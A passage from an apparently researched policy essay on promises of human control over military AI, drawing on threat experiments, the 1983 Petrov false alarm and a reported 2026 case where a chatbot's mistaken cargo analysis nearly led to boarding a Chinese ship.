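A promise of human control might also reduce danger by reassuring the rival, even if the people in charge were no better than machines. Experiments on threats provide limited evidence on whether it would.

According to Payne, a 2025 survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. If a machine will retaliate whatever happens, its owner cannot back down at the last moment. This gives governments a reason not to pledge human control, or to pledge it while hinting that some of their systems might respond automatically. A rival that knows this has some reason to doubt the pledge.

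Leaders may also keep a promise because they fear their own public. In a 2007 survey experiment, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out of the conflict. Fearon's idea of tying hands relies on this kind of reaction. But voters would have to find out that a president had broken a promise of human control, and if he did so to protect American troops, they might forgive it more easily than backing down from a threat.

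Neither experiment included a pledge of human control. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could tell military officers about an ambiguous attack by a rival's drones, vary whether the rival had promised human control, and ask the officers whether they think the attack was deliberate and how to respond. The results could also show whether a pledge makes accidents harder to excuse.

### The false alarm of 1983

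Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to judge whether the attack was real, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed the alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

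Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, didn't confirm the launches. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even.

An officer who was only required to be involved could have passed the warning on without comment. Petrov helped because he understood the system's weaknesses, had another source to compare it with and could report his own judgement. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook up to date during the alarm, but a military that wants officers to question machines would do better to reward them for doing so.

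The evidence cannot show that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. He could not launch anything himself, and the senior officers and political leaders above him might also have doubted the warning. The story relies heavily on the recollections of Petrov and a former commander, which became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed. It is also famous because he turned out to be right, but the same reasoning would have misled an officer during a small but real attack.

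### The Chinese ship

The false intelligence report of spring 2026 is the nearest thing to a modern example, and it directly involved the United States and China. War on the Rocks mentions it only briefly. Lillis and Cohen (2026) gave the original account in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which CNN published on 18 September.

According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which summarises CNN's reporting, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from a Chinese ship's manifest, along with classified intercepts and public information. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into an intelligence report, which circulated through the US military during the war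 with Iran.

Officers treated the report as ordinary intelligence, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had helped to produce it and that it had misidentified the cargo.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says that four people told CNN about the planned interception and two described the preparations to board. That is fairly strong support for a report based on anonymous sources, though the sources could share a motive, such as opposition to the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii that had supplied the intelligence did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.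 Both newspapers repeat CNN's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is much weaker, because it is one unnamed person's opinion about what would have happened next. An earlier case suggests that war was not inevitable. In 1993 the United States alleged that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After a weeks-long standoff, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute stayed diplomatic. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, because someone could have been shot. The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence agencies made this sort of mistake long before chatbots existed.

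People were involved at every step of the 2026 incident. A person chose what to give the chatbot and sent out the result, and others planned the operation. They still came close to acting on a false report, partly because the second use of AI had put a doubtful conclusion into the standard format that officers were used to trusting. The military avoided the mistake when someone asked where the information came from. The incident could support either side of the argument about human control, since people both let the error through and caught it. But those who caught it had looked at the evidence behind the report instead of only reading its conclusion.

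The Indian Express reported that one of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. Some intelligence officials also said analysts felt pressure to produce and share reports faster. If these accounts are right, the error was probably not just one analyst's carelessness, but a single unnamed source is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

In a second case from the Iran war, the military missed a note identifying one target as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The command reviewed its targets before the operations, but a further vetting step was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be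 unthinkable. A commander can skip an optional check without breaking a rule that a human must be involved.

### Which wording the evidence favours

Merely having a person present has some value. In the easier rounds of the aircraft test, most people who received wrong advice did not change their answers to match it. But the evidence favours a promise that the person will have independent information, time and authority to refuse.

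The evidence is strongest for independent information. Without it, even a skilled reviewer in the aircraft test could not tell good advice from bad. Petrov could compare the satellite data with radar, and the officials who stopped the boarding had looked into how the report was made. The information must really be independent, since three reports based on the same chatbot's answer are still one source.

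Time probably matters almost as much, because an officer needs it to consult a second source. The aircraft test can't show how much time matters, because participants had little of it in every round and the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. More time helps little if the officer spends it rereading the same recommendation.

Authority to refuse is the hardest of the three to judge from experiments, because participants could ignore the advice without angering a commander. The evidence for it comes mostly from incidents, and the Vincennes incident shows that people can use this authority badly. Training on realistic mistakes, including cases where the machine is right and the officer's instinct is wrong, might help.

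A declaration could state these requirements in a sentence or two. For example, it could require that before a state attacks another nuclear power on the basis of an AI-assisted warning, a named officer must compare the warning with a source that did not use the same software or data, and may delay the attack until this is done. This rule would have applied to the Chinese ship if the text counted an armed boarding as an attack. It would not suit automatic defences against incoming missiles, because nobody would have time to consult a second source.
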